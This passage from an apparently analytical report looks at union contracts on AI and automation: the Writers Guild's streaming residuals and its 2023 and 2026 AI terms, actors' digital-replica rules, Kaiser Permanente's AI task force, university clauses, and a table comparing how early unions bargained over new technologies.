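This was the most valuable early clause the writers ever signed. When Netflix began commissioning expensive original series three years later, the Guild's contract already covered their writers. Without it, the Guild would have had to organize each streaming service from scratch, which would have put it in the same position as the taxi drivers. Writers Guild of America East's *High-Budget SVOD Residuals*, a guide to pay on subscription services, credits the strike with winning the Guild that jurisdiction and predicts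 that these services will become writers' largest employer.

The cash terms were weaker. For shows streamed free with advertising, writers got a flat fee in the first two years and a different formula in the third, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Impact of the Writers Guild Settlement on Digital Content Distribution*. For permanent downloads, the studios kept the one-fifth base from the cassette era, even though downloads have no manufacturing or shipping costs. The residual on a downloaded film is 20 percent of 1.8 percent, or 0.36 percent, for the first 50,000 copies and 0.65 percent after that.

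### What a streaming episode pays

For a drama or comedy made for a subscription service, the writers' residual does not depend on sales, because the service does not sell individual episodes. The Directors Guild of America's *Securing the Future* describes how the directors negotiated a formula in 2014 based on the number of subscribers. Three years later they tripled the payments, and the other unions adopted them. For each year an episode stays on the service, its writer gets

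$$\text{residual} = \text{base} \times \text{year percentage} \times \text{subscriber factor}$$

The base depends on the episode's length. The year percentage starts at 45 percent and falls to 40 percent in the second year and 35 percent in the third. The subscriber factor was 150 percent for services with more than 45 million subscribers in the US and Canada, and 65 percent for those with between 5 million and 20 million.

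The table applies the formula to the first year of a one-hour episode with one writer, made for one of the largest services. It uses the rates in the contract text published by the Writers Guild of America (2023).

| | Written in 2022, released before 2024 | Written in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | $29,657 | $30,398 |
| Domestic payment (base × 45% × 150%) | $20,018 | $20,519 |
| Foreign payment | $7,006 | $12,311 |
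| Total for an ordinary show | $27,025 | $32,830 |
| Bonus for a hit | none | $16,415 |
| Total for a hit | $27,025 | $49,245 |

The left-hand column shows why writers were unhappy by 2023. They were paid the same for a hit as for a flop. The foreign payment was a flat 35 percent of the domestic one, however many subscribers the service had abroad. The subscriber count for an episode was fixed when the episode was written and applied "in perpetuity", so a writer who worked for a small service that later grew was still paid using the small service's factor.

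Under the 2023 contract, the writer of a half-hour network comedy gets $13,781 each time the episode reruns in prime time. The writer of a half-hour episode on the largest streaming services gets $18,062 for a full year of unlimited viewing worldwide, about 1.3 times the payment for one prime-time rerun.

Writers' complaints went beyond residuals. The 2008 strike had given the Guild jurisdiction over shows that had few or no agreed terms, and some of those gaps lasted 15 years. Talk and game shows made for streaming got their first minimum terms only in 2023, as did shows made for ad-supported free services. Streaming seasons were also short and their writing staffs small, which affected many writers more than any residual formula did.

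Film writers had less to complain about. The screenwriter John August published the residuals on two of his films and found that streaming largely made up for the decline in home video. His 2019 film *Aladdin* had generated $1.3 million in residuals. When a studio licenses a finished film to a streaming service, the writer gets 1.2 percent of the fee, four times the effective rate on the first million dollars of home video revenue.

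The bonus that writers won in 2023 applies to shows whose views in 90 days equal at least a fifth of a service's domestic subscribers. The service calculates views by dividing the hours streamed by the running time. In the contract's example, subscribers watch 70 million hours of a 5.8-hour season, or about 12 million views. On a service with 50 million subscribers, that equals 24.1 percent of subscribers, so the season qualifies. If the Guild doubts the service's figures, it can send in an auditor, who may answer only yes or no.

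### The 2023 strike and the terms for AI

The writers struck from May 2 to September 27, 2023, which the law firm DLA Piper (2023) counts as 148 days. Like the record companies in 1942, the studios had a back catalog to rely on, and streaming services could keep showing it indefinitely. But the services needed new shows to keep their subscribers. The actors also went on strike on July 14, which stopped most of the productions that already had finished scripts.

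ChatGPT had been public for ten months when the contract was signed. Nobody has measured how much scriptwriting involved AI, but it was probably very little, so the clause was early by the dating used here. The AI terms make up Article 72 of the contract:

| Subject | The rule | What the company may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorship | AI is not a writer, and the text it produces is not "literary material" | Generate scripts and stories with AI |
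| Pay | An AI draft does not count as assigned material, so it cannot lower the fee | Hand a writer an AI draft to rework |
| Credit and rights | An AI draft is not source material and cannot cost the writer credit or separated rights | The same |
| Disclosure | The company must tell a writer that the material was AI-produced | Keep its AI use from the public |
| Writers' own use | A writer may use AI if the company consents, and the result counts as the writer's work | Refuse consent, or set conditions |
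| Compulsion | The company may not require a writer to use AI that generates text | Require other AI, such as a plagiarism checker |
| Training | No rule; each side reserves its legal rights | Argue that training on scripts is lawful |
| Information | Meetings at least twice a year, if the Guild asks | Insist on confidentiality |

The pay rule is the strongest of these. A writer who reworks another person's screenplay normally earns a rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for a first draft. Without the rule, a studio could have generated a bad script with AI and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. In one example in the contract, a company that gives a writer an AI screenplay to rewrite must pay the minimum for a full screenplay, plus an extra sum due when a writer starts from nothing. If the company then hires a second writer, that person gets a rewrite fee and the first writer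 is treated as the original author.

The credit rule works similarly, and it affects pay because only credited writers receive residuals. The author of an original story also keeps "separated rights", such as the right to payment for a sequel. If an AI draft counted as source material, the human writer would be adapting an existing work and could lose those rights.

The New York typographers' rules made every use of the new machines more expensive. The writers' rule only stops studios from using AI to reduce a writer's fee, so it gives them no reason to avoid AI for other purposes.

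### What the studios remained free to do

Article 72 does not require a company to hire a writer, and a studio could film a script generated entirely by software without breaking any of the rules in the table. The main deterrent is copyright law, which in the United States protects only human authorship, so anybody could copy the unprotected parts of such a script. The contract addresses this risk by letting a company reject a writer's use of AI if it could affect "the copyrightability or exploitation of the work".

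Studios may also use AI for tasks related to writing, such as summarizing submitted scripts, comparing story ideas or planning a budget. They may hire fewer writers if those who remain agree to use AI and work faster. The ban on requiring AI protects writers who refuse to use it, but someone who needs the next job may not feel free to refuse when colleagues have agreed.

The pay rule covers only previously unpublished AI text. The Guild saw that a company could avoid it by posting an AI story online and then hiring a writer to adapt it. The companies promised not to publish AI material to evade the rule, but proving why a company published something would be difficult.

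The contract's largest gap was training, the process by which an AI model learns from existing text. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the contract only reserves the right to argue that training on writers' work violates the agreement or the law. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts they commission, so the Guild could not simply rely on its members' ownership. It kept open the argument that writers with separated rights might object to training because those rights include it.

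The directors, who had settled in June without a strike, got less. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), their contract placed no limits on training and promised only two meetings a year to discuss what payment, if any, would be appropriate.

### The 2026 contract

The Guild reached its next agreement in early April 2026, about a month before the old one expired and without a strike. Members approved it on April 24 by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). It runs from May 2, 2026, to May 1, 2030, a year longer than usual, which fixes its AI terms for four years.

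The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) keeps all of Article 72 and adds one paragraph on AI training. A company that licenses scripts to train AI must notify the Guild in writing and, if the Guild asks, meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". The Guild has no right to refuse the license, and the company has no duty to pay writers for it. The words "if any" are close to what the directors accepted in 2023.

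Even the duty to give notice is narrow, because it applies only when a license meets all of these conditions:

- The licensee is not affiliated with the company. If Amazon's studio supplied scripts to Amazon's own AI developers, no notice would be due.
- The company gets paid for the license.
- The AI system is commercially available and open to the public.
- The purpose is to create new outputs.

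In September 2024 the studio Lionsgate announced that the AI company Runway would train a model on its film and television library for Lionsgate's own use. A similar deal signed today might not require notice, because the model would not be open to the public. The notice clause is better suited to deals in which a studio sells its archive to a large chatbot developer.

John August, who co-chaired the Guild's negotiating committee, told *The Hollywood Reporter* before the talks that one goal was to establish a claim to pay whenever employers used members' scripts to produce AI output. His remark comes second-hand, through *Writers Guild Secures Four Year Deal Hollywood Labor Wars Cool*, an article on the machine-written news site The Slop, but it fits the outcome, in which the Guild got discussions about payment rather than the payment it had sought.

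The Writers Guild of America seems to have used most of its bargaining power on health insurance. Its *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* explains that health plan costs had been rising 13 percent a year while the industry's contraction reduced the number of jobs. A writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year for contributions to cover the average cost of care. The companies agreed to contribute another $280 million over four years. The same deal raises minimum pay only 1.5 percent in the first year, and members will pay higher premiums and deductibles from 2027.

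In the bargaining model, the writers' disagreement payoff was worse in 2026 than in 2023. Members who had been short of work for two years could not afford to lose five months' income, and a strike would have cut off contributions to a plan that was already failing. Unlike the record companies, the studios were also being asked to pay for a use that had not yet brought them much visible revenue.

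Opinions of the deal vary with what people expected. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) found the AI language fairly light and called the extra year a notable concession. Jackson Lewis, which advises employers, describes the writers' and actors' contracts as a move from baseline protections to more comprehensive rules. That fits the actors' contract, but the writers added only the one paragraph.

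The early clause shaped the later one. Article 72 already protected writers' pay and credit when the 2026 negotiations began, and the companies did not get any of those protections removed. But it contained nothing on payment for AI training, and the writers found it much harder to add that right without a strike than to keep the protections they had.

### Actors and their copies

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023. Its main demands on AI were consent and compensation, and AI was still among the unresolved issues when talks collapsed on October 11. Actors have a more direct stake than writers because a studio can scan an actor's face and body and place the copy in scenes the actor never performed.

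The contract that ended the strike set different terms for three kinds of digital performer. For a replica made with the actor's participation, the studio needed consent based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and had to pay for the days the actor would have worked. For a replica assembled from existing footage or recordings, it needed consent and had to negotiate a fee, with no minimum. A wholly synthetic performer did not depict a recognizable person, so there was no individual to ask for consent. If the studio used one in a role that a human would have played, it had to notify the union and bargain over payment, if any, but did not have to show that it needed a synthetic performer.

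This last category became less hypothetical in September 2025, when the maker of Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", said that talent agents were interested in representing it. In the 2026 contract, the union won a rule that producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or a digital capture of one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. Over 90 percent of those voting approved the contract, though only about 19 percent of eligible members voted. Like the writers' contract, it lasts four years.

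Union leaders expect the rule to keep the use of AI actors minimal. Its effect will depend on what counts as "value". A creature that no human could play would presumably pass. A synthetic shopkeeper with two lines, whose only advantage is costing less than an actor, should fail if "value" means value to the film, but might pass if it includes savings to the producer. Disputes go to arbitration, so an arbitrator will probably have to decide, and the West Coast dockworkers' loss over crane staffing shows that a union cannot count on winning.

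The rule is still stronger than any protection the writers have, because a studio must justify replacing an actor with software but not generating a script. The difference may reflect the unions' priorities, but actors also have an easier case to make to the public and to legislators, since a copied face is more obviously somebody's property than a style of dialogue.

### How the AI terms have held up

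There is little public record of enforcement under Article 72. On its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on November 13, the Writers Guild of America West asks members to report any AI they encounter at work and lists its actions since 2023. The list consists of letters, court briefs and comments on legislation, with no grievance or arbitration ruling. The absence of rulings is weak evidence of compliance, because the list concerns policy and unions often settle grievances privately.

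The Guild already interprets one of its rules more broadly than the contract's wording. It tells members that a company must disclose whether any material it gives them is AI-generated or incorporates AI-generated text. Under the contract, the duty arises when a company gives a writer material "produced by" generative AI and instructs the writer to use it as the basis for a script. If an executive asks a chatbot for a story outline, rewrites half of it and sends it to a writer as notes, the Guild's interpretation would require disclosure, but a studio could argue that the contract does not. The Guild also tells members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings because it says a transcript amounts to free written work, though Article 72 has no specific rule on transcripts.

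Actors' disputes have been more visible. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over an AI-generated voice for Darth Vader in the video game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the late actor who created the voice, had agreed to the use. The union complained that the company had not bargained with it over replacing the work of living actors who imitate Jones in games. The dispute arose under a different contract from the film and television one, but it shows that consent alone does not protect an occupation, because one performer's permission can eliminate work for others.

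Studios have been more open about using AI for images than for scripts. In July 2025 Netflix said that it had used generative AI to create a shot of a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and that the work was done about ten times faster than with conventional effects. The writers' terms would not limit such a use.

In December 2024, the Guild sent a letter urging the heads of seven entertainment companies to stop developers from taking writers' work to train AI. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney six months later, but the Guild's magazine was still calling on studios to "come off the sidelines" in September 2026 (Henerson, 2026). If the studios win such cases, they will receive the money as copyright owners, and writers will have only their right to a meeting if the studios then sell licenses.

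Employment has fallen sharply, but the timing suggests that AI is not the main cause. The Guild's West branch counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 percent fewer than in the season before. That season began during the strike, and streaming companies had started to cut spending in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The number of scripted series fell from about 600 that year to 516 in 2023, according to the cable network FX. When the Guild explained the 2026 contract to members, it blamed the lost jobs on "industry contraction." AI may have reduced hiring since then, but the decline in production is large enough to hide the effect, and studios do not have to report how many writers they would have hired without AI.

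Television writers' most useful protection against AI may be contract terms that do not mention it. The 2023 contract set the first minimum sizes for writers' rooms and guaranteed the length of some jobs. The 2026 contract extended a requirement to keep two writers, besides the head writer, employed while a series is in production. Like the crane staffing rule that East Coast dockworkers won in 2025, these terms require a set number of people regardless of what the technology can do. They apply only to series that studios decide to make, and film writers have no equivalent.

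## Hospitals, universities and public services: unions bargaining while AI spreads

Hollywood's writers had a contract clause on AI by the end of 2023. Many nurses, college teachers and government employees also had unions by then, but few had contracts that mentioned AI. Their unions are now bargaining over it while employers introduce it. Nobody has measured how much hospital or university work involves AI, so saying that these clauses were negotiated during its spread is a judgment. The unions have mostly won information and seats on committees. Stronger protections are rarer, and some predate the technology.

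### Kaiser Permanente's joint bodies

Kaiser Permanente is a nonprofit that insures 12.9 million Americans and treats them in its own hospitals and clinics. Its unions have had a formal partnership with management since 1997. One group of them, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's 240,000 employees and agreed with the company on terms for AI in August 2025. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) watched a subgroup of 17 union and 17 management representatives work for more than 150 hours, and they describe the process in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. The subgroup used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone settles on terms.

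The agreement relies on groups at two levels. A national task force of five union and five management members discusses AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. At the lower level, more than 3,500 existing "unit-based teams" bring together the workers and managers of one department to improve how they work. These teams are to be trained to spot uses for AI, and their ideas are to be recorded in an improved company database. The negotiators never settled which regional body would link the two levels.

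The longest argument was over when to consult workers. The unions wanted a say "at inception", when Kaiser was still defining the problem and had not yet chosen a product. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser started planning for implementation. They pointed out that Kaiser's regions buy technology separately and that vendor negotiations are confidential. One warned that a promise about "inception" would produce endless grievances, because pilots start in many places and nobody could say when each one began. The unions answered that tools bought without staff input had caused the delays that managers wanted to avoid.

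During the talks, UFCW Local 324's *June National Bargaining Update* (2025) told members that Kaiser "must engage workers early in planning and implementation". The final wording in Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) is looser. Employees will have input into a technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution.

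Neither the task force nor the teams have veto power. The task force makes recommendations, which management can reject. Union members had proposed joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that those committees handle financial and confidential matters. The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible.

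Kaiser must tell the union about new AI that tracks productivity or performance, "per local practice", and disputes go through the local contracts. The agreement also calls for human evaluation and "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". The two sides settled on that phrase after disagreeing over who may override software. Managers had argued that licensed clinicians already have that authority by law, but the unions also represent many people without a license.

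Discussion at the task force does not replace local notice and bargaining over a technology's effects, so the unions kept their rights under federal law when they joined it.

Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement's statement of values sets no clear, enforceable limits, but they call the deal a landmark because it gives workers repeated chances to influence decisions during the contract. Their praise deserves some caution because Kochan had briefed both sides on involving workers in AI decisions before becoming an observer, and both sides could suggest changes to a draft of the report. The report's evidence also ends with the signing. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, around August 2026, a month after the report came out.

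The researchers saw a problem that could limit the task force. Few of the managers in the subgroup chose or bought technology, and some told the researchers privately that existing joint committees produced little of value. If the same kind of manager sits on the task force, the unions will be advising people who don't make the decisions.

### The job protection from 1999

The subgroup spent little time on layoffs because Kaiser's unions already had a job guarantee. The Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999) commits Kaiser to redeploying displaced workers instead of laying them off. Suppose software takes over the work of a medical coder who earns $40 an hour and the closest available job pays $32. The coder keeps the $40 rate for a year and, where possible, has first claim on vacancies in the old occupation. After the year, the pay falls to $32 unless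 the region has agreed on something better.

The guarantee also protects people whose ideas lead to automation, since nobody may lose employment for taking part in a partnership program. Without it, asking thousands of teams to suggest uses for AI would mean asking them to risk their own jobs.

It has a large gap, however, because Kaiser's leadership can declare "extraordinary circumstances", and the listed examples include technological changes that affect job classifications. The two sides then review what is appropriate, and the usual minimum terms do not automatically apply. AI that eliminated most coding or call-center work would fit that description well.

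The protection has been useful so far. Kochan and colleagues report that it was especially helpful when Kaiser moved to electronic medical records. SEIU-UHW, a union outside the Alliance, tells its members that Kaiser must negotiate over eliminated positions for at least 60 days before the year of protection starts, and that earlier talks produced better early-retirement and severance packages. When the deal was new, a critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections* conceded that a year of security was unusually strong. That protection is still much weaker than the lifetime jobs that New York's typographers won in 1974.

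*Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Kaiser's reply to the workers that "AI automates tasks, not jobs". That may be true of most current tools. But if software does a third of each clerk's tasks in a group of nine, Kaiser needs only six clerks, and it can reach that number by leaving three vacancies unfilled. The 1999 agreement lists attrition among the acceptable methods.

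### How secure the Kaiser terms are

Kaiser and the unions settled the AI terms before pay talks broke down. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025. The largest later walkout, by nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, lasted four weeks in early 2026. Kaiser meanwhile ended national bargaining and dealt with each union separately. The unions eventually accepted the 21.5 percent raise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October. By April, members had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026).

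Kochan and colleagues report that the parties attached the AI agreement to each local contract. How binding it is may depend on how bargaining subjects are divided, which Kaiser proposed changing in March. Kaiser Permanente's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), drafted for three of the unions, moves wages, benefits and other mandatory subjects of bargaining into local contracts that run to June 2029. Permissive subjects, such as unit-based teams and task forces, go into a separate partnership addendum, whose first term ends on December 31, 2026. If the parties can't agree on a new term, the addendum lasts only as long as the wider partnership does, and talks on how to "reconstitute" that partnership are also due to end on December 31.

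The memorandum does not mention AI, but the new task force looks like a permissive subject. OFNHP (2026), one of the three unions, told members that the advantage of moving terms into the local contract was being able to file grievances over violations. The 1999 job protection stays in force under the memorandum, so Kaiser's workers may have stronger rights under the old agreement than under the new one.

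Kochan and colleagues argue that ordinary bargaining over demands could not have produced the AI agreement. They are probably right about the joint bodies, which needed managers' cooperation. But problem-solving tends to produce terms both sides can accept, and the unions did not get a veto over AI. They had used their strikes to press for pay, not for a veto.

### Universities and colleges

The clearest limit on layoffs among the college clauses in the American Federation of Teachers' toolkit (AFT, 2026) comes from Eastern Illinois University. In a 2026 memorandum, the university promised not to eliminate union-represented positions through layoffs, or reduce anyone's appointment level, "as a direct result" of using generative AI.

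The union will have difficulty proving that AI caused a layoff. If a department adopts AI grading, enlarges its classes, and lays off two lecturers a year later, citing low enrollment, the union would have to show that AI was the direct reason. The promise also allows cuts by attrition. Kaiser's guarantee covers displacement from many causes but protects pay for only a year, whereas Eastern Illinois's covers only layoffs directly caused by AI but has no such time limit.

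The City University of New York's 2023–27 contract avoids the question of cause by requiring the instructor of record for every course, online or not, to hold a job title in the instructional staff. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a course taught entirely by software would violate it. It works like a dockworkers' jurisdiction clause, though by itself it doesn't limit how many students the university can assign to one instructor with AI's help. Illinois law similarly bars its community colleges from using AI as a course's only source of instruction. This law also protects teachers who have no union.

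Library, archive and museum staff at the University of Michigan won two unusual rights. They decide for themselves when AI is appropriate in their work, and the university must get an employee's written consent before imitating their voice or likeness.

The other clauses in the toolkit are mostly promises to talk:

- Oregon State University has a joint committee on generative AI that meets once a year.
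- Brown University will notify its postdoctoral researchers' union of AI policies that affect working conditions, and discuss them.
- Miami University's librarians can raise concerns in a committee, and the university "may also consider" the committee's guidelines.
- Heartland Community College must give a faculty committee vendor contracts and details of data collection when asked. The committee then makes formal recommendations.

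Unions want much more than this. The proposals in *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education* (Kresge, Rader and colleagues, 2026) include an elected board with a veto over educational technology and the power to have harmful systems withdrawn. *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026) reports that faculty, graduate students and staff at the University of Pittsburgh are seeking contract protection against AI teachers and AI evaluators. The faculty union rallied before a bargaining session in September 2026. A ban on AI evaluators would go beyond Eastern Illinois's promise, because software that rates teachers can affect their careers without eliminating any position.

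### The case for waiting

Some employers refuse to discuss AI clauses at all. According to *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026), unions in British Columbia bargaining for health care workers, teachers and longshore workers have all met the argument that nobody knows yet what AI is and that it is moving too fast.

The British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT) is one example. Its faculty and staff association began bargaining in October 2025 with three proposals on AI:

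- adding AI to the contract's existing language on technological change
- setting up a joint committee
- requiring the institute to disclose AI surveillance and have a person review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI

Chris Hudson, a BCIT vice-president, answered that the pace of change made it "impractical" to agree on wording. Hudson added that the institute already had an AI council made up of its own leaders, and that the answer might change in three to five years.

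The argument has some merit. Hollywood's writers and the musicians' union both signed early payment formulas that served them badly once the market grew, and an early agreement can hurt an employer too. A clause that names particular products could be obsolete before the contract expires. But none of the three proposals set a price or named a product. Human review of a dismissal makes sense whatever the software can do, and a committee is a standard way to handle a subject that keeps changing. British Columbia's teachers asked only for a committee, and their union says the employer would not discuss it.

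Film crews in the province already have AI terms. Local 891 of the stage and film workers' union IATSE represents about 10,000 people. Its contract, which took effect in 2025, defines machine learning and generative AI, requires employers to consult the union before they deploy an AI tool, and protects crew members from liability if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Crystal Braunwarth, who represents the local, says the wording "holds up" but needs a revamp. This is fair evidence that the definitions can be written, though they have been tested for only a year and Braunwarth has an interest in defending them.

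The crews had an advantage because their wording derives from deals that film employers had already made with other IATSE locals around the time of the Hollywood strikes. The BCIT union had no such precedent, and its president said AI was not a top priority. It dropped the proposals and ratified a contract in May 2026, so the employer lost nothing by refusing them. The crews' terms are also modest, because they provide for consultation but do not let the crews refuse a tool.

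### The Ontario ruling

Hospital workers in Ontario cannot legally strike, so when talks fail an arbitration board writes the contract. In August 2026 a three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston wrote one for 14,000 allied and paramedical staff at 57 hospitals. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), their union, OPSEU, had asked for notice whenever hospitals anticipated using AI. The board declined, finding that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

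The ruling was only a partial defeat for OPSEU. The board did not accept that AI is too new to bargain over, and the union can quote the board's reasoning if a hospital claims that the old article doesn't apply. But the union did not win the earlier and simpler trigger it proposed, which would have required a hospital to tell the union as soon as it planned to use AI. Without it, the union may have to show that a given tool counts as a technological change. The contract expires on March 31, 2027, so OPSEU can soon try again.

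Boards like this one usually try to reproduce what the parties would have agreed to on their own, which makes them reluctant to award something new. Unions that rely on arbitration, including the ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts, therefore have reason to negotiate a clause somewhere first. OPSEU says it is raising AI at almost every bargaining table in the province. The Canadian Union of Public Employees argues that no single AI clause is enough and tells its locals to strengthen the whole contract, including bans on contracting out.

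### Common terms and rare ones

*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, is the largest collection of American union contract provisions on workplace technology. It includes provisions from more than 175 agreements, gathered after a review of over 500 contracts. Because the inventory is a set of examples, it shows what unions have won but not how many workers are covered.

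For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) asked 1,634 American union members in early 2025 what their contracts required. About 38 percent reported at least one term on automated management or monitoring, most often notice to workers and least often a right to see the data collected. Education was among the sectors where such terms were least common, and the Postal Service was among those where they were most common. Close to half the members did not know enough about their contract to answer, so the true figures are uncertain. The survey did not ask about generative AI.

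Excerpts from the inventory in the higher education guide show that early consultation, which Kaiser's managers thought impractical, exists elsewhere. A postal workers' committee discusses new machinery "from the conceptual stage onward" but does not decide on it. One nurses' contract lets a committee help select, design and test any technology that affects nursing care, but the committee can only make recommendations. Shared decision-making is harder to find. Air traffic controllers have it for a tool that helps them space aircraft, and a workgroup of union and employer representatives oversees the tool.

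What separates these terms is the union's position when management goes ahead anyway:

| Contract | What the union has | If management goes ahead anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaiser Permanente | A task force that recommends | The union can object but not block |
| Oregon State | A yearly committee meeting | The committee can discuss it |
| Heartland | Information on request, and recommendations | The union can insist on the information only |
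| Air traffic controllers' spacing tool | Joint decisions | Acting without the union breaks the agreement |
| Michigan library staff | Consent to copying a voice or likeness | Copying without consent breaks the contract |
| Eastern Illinois | No layoffs directly caused by generative AI | The union must prove the cause |
| City University of New York | An instructor for every course | A course without one breaks the contract |

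A duty to consult can still have force if the employer must consult before turning a tool on. College staff in Spokane, Washington, kept new AI features in their online learning system turned off because the required discussion had not taken place, according to the teachers' union NEA. In journalism, CWA counts 58 newsroom contracts with language on AI. Allwork.Space reports that an arbitrator found *Politico*'s management had violated its union contract, and that the company later dismantled the AI tools involved.

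## What timing explains and what it does not

Hospital and college unions are still bargaining over AI, but most of the older cases have ended. The table lists the cases roughly by how early the first contract clause came. A question mark follows a date that is estimated or weakly supported. "Not yet" means the technology does less than half of the relevant work.

| Workers and technology | Union since | First clause | Half spread | Main terms | Who kept the work | Share of gains | Control of pace |
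| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Early** | | | | | | | |
| West Coast docks, containers | 1934 | 1960 | 1970s? | Fixed fund; job guarantee to 1966 | Members; hours halved by 1977 | Under a quarter of labor savings to 1966 | None |
| New York docks, containers | 1910s | 1959 | 1970s? | Royalty; guaranteed income | Members; workforce shrank | Pay for idle hours | Slower crew cuts |
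| New York typographers, automated typesetting | 1850? | 1948 | About 1978? | Veto from 1965; lifetime jobs from 1974 | Members, unless the paper closed | Secure jobs, pensions | Strong for 26 years |
| Screenwriters, home video | 1941 | 1971 or 1973? | 1980s? | Percentage, later on a fifth of receipts | Not at issue | Very small | None |
| Musicians, streaming | 1896? | 1994 | By 2017 | 5% of digital radio; 1% of on-demand | Not at issue | Fair on radio, tiny on demand | None |
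| Screenwriters, internet | 1941 | 2001 | 2010s or later? | Jurisdiction from 2008 | Guild writers | Modest | None |
| West Coast docks, robots | 1934 | 2008 | Not yet | Maintenance work for the right to automate | Fewer driving jobs | High pay | Little before 2023 |
| East Coast docks, robots | 1910s | 2018 | Not yet | Ban on full automation to 2030 | Members so far | Large raise in 2025 | Strong |
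| Screenwriters, AI | 1941 | 2023 | Not yet? | Fees and credit protected | No promise | Full first-draft pay | None |
| Actors and singers, AI copies | 1930s? | 2023–24 | Not yet? | Consent and payment | Some protection | Fees for copies | Some |
| **During** | | | | | | | |
| British dockers, containers | By 1947 | 1972? | By 1976 | No forced redundancy until 1989 | Members, for 17 years | Severance pay | Two-year ban at Tilbury |
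| Hospital and college staff, AI | Varies | 2023–26 | Unknown | Committees; few firm limits | Limited promises | None so far | Mostly advice |
| **Late** | | | | | | | |
| Musicians, records | 1896? | 1943 | Before 1942? | Royalty to a concert fund | Paid concerts for some | Small but lasting | Only during the bans |
| Taxi and app drivers, ride-hailing | 2026 | None yet in US | By 2017 (New York) | City pay floor | Taxi drivers, for less | Little | City cap |
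| **No clause** | | | | | | | |
| Theater musicians, sound film | 1896? | None | 1929? | None | About half lost their jobs | None | None |
| London printers, computer typesetting | Before 1986 | None at Wapping | 1986? | Dismissal | None | None | Delay until 1986 |
| Instrumentalists, AI music | 1896? | None yet | Unknown | In talks | Open | Open | Open |
| App drivers, robotaxis | 2026 | None yet | Not yet | Some states keep the cars out | Open | Open | Strong, through politics |

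Whether a case counts as bargaining before or after a technology spread depends partly on the bargaining itself. A union that blocks a machine, as New York's typographers did, will appear to have bargained early because it kept the machine from spreading.

### Is earlier better?

In a 2023 article in DT Next, Adam Seth Litwin, a labor relations scholar at Cornell University, used two of these cases to argue that unions should bargain over new technology instead of resisting it. West Coast dockworkers accepted containers in 1960 and won wage and job guarantees, while London's newspaper unions resisted and were defeated at Wapping in 1986. Litwin traces the dockworkers' strategy to the United Mine Workers, whose leader, John L. Lewis, signed a 1950 agreement that encouraged large mines to mechanize and gave miners and retirees part of the returns.

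The contrast between the dockworkers and the printers concerns attitude at least as much as timing. Both had unions long before the technology arrived. Shipping lines still needed longshoremen in 1960, but News International already had a plant it could run without its printers. Litwin also makes the early deals look better than they were. The dockworkers gave up their guarantee in 1966, just before containers began to cut their hours. Litwin says the screenwriters won a fair share of any performance gains from AI, but their contract only stops a studio from using AI to lower a writer's fee.

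Early clauses have a mixed record. Six of them dealt with technologies that have since become widespread:

- Two served workers well. New York's dockworkers built a guaranteed income on theirs, and the screenwriters had jurisdiction over internet programs before Netflix commissioned any.
- Three aged badly. They were the home video formula, the musicians' 1 percent of on-demand streaming and the West Coast dockworkers' guarantee, which had a capped budget.
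- The typographers' veto is harder to classify. It held machines back for decades and its members ended up with jobs for life, but Washington's typographers got the same promise while letting the machines in.

The content of a clause seems to have mattered more than its date. The two successful agreements gave workers either the work or an income that did not depend on revenue from the technology. The failed agreements fixed a sum or a percentage before anyone knew how large the market would be or how employers would count it.

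Some groups that bargained late still won gains. Musicians won a lasting royalty on records. British dockers were the last of the three groups facing containers to get a guarantee, and theirs was the strongest. But theater musicians, who had been in a union for three decades and saw sound film coming, won no national terms.

Timing does explain why early protections tend to last. Employers seldom manage to remove a protection at the next negotiation once it is in a contract, so an early clause sets a minimum for later ones. The screenwriters kept every AI protection from 2023 in their 2026 contract without a strike. Taxi and app drivers had no union in the 2010s, so they had no such minimum apart from what New York City imposed. But contract terms are also hard for unions to change, which kept writers on the home video formula for more than 40 years.

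### Broad unions and narrow ones

Parker, whose history of the New York typographers covers their long resistance, explains union behavior by how many occupations a union represents, without reference to dates.

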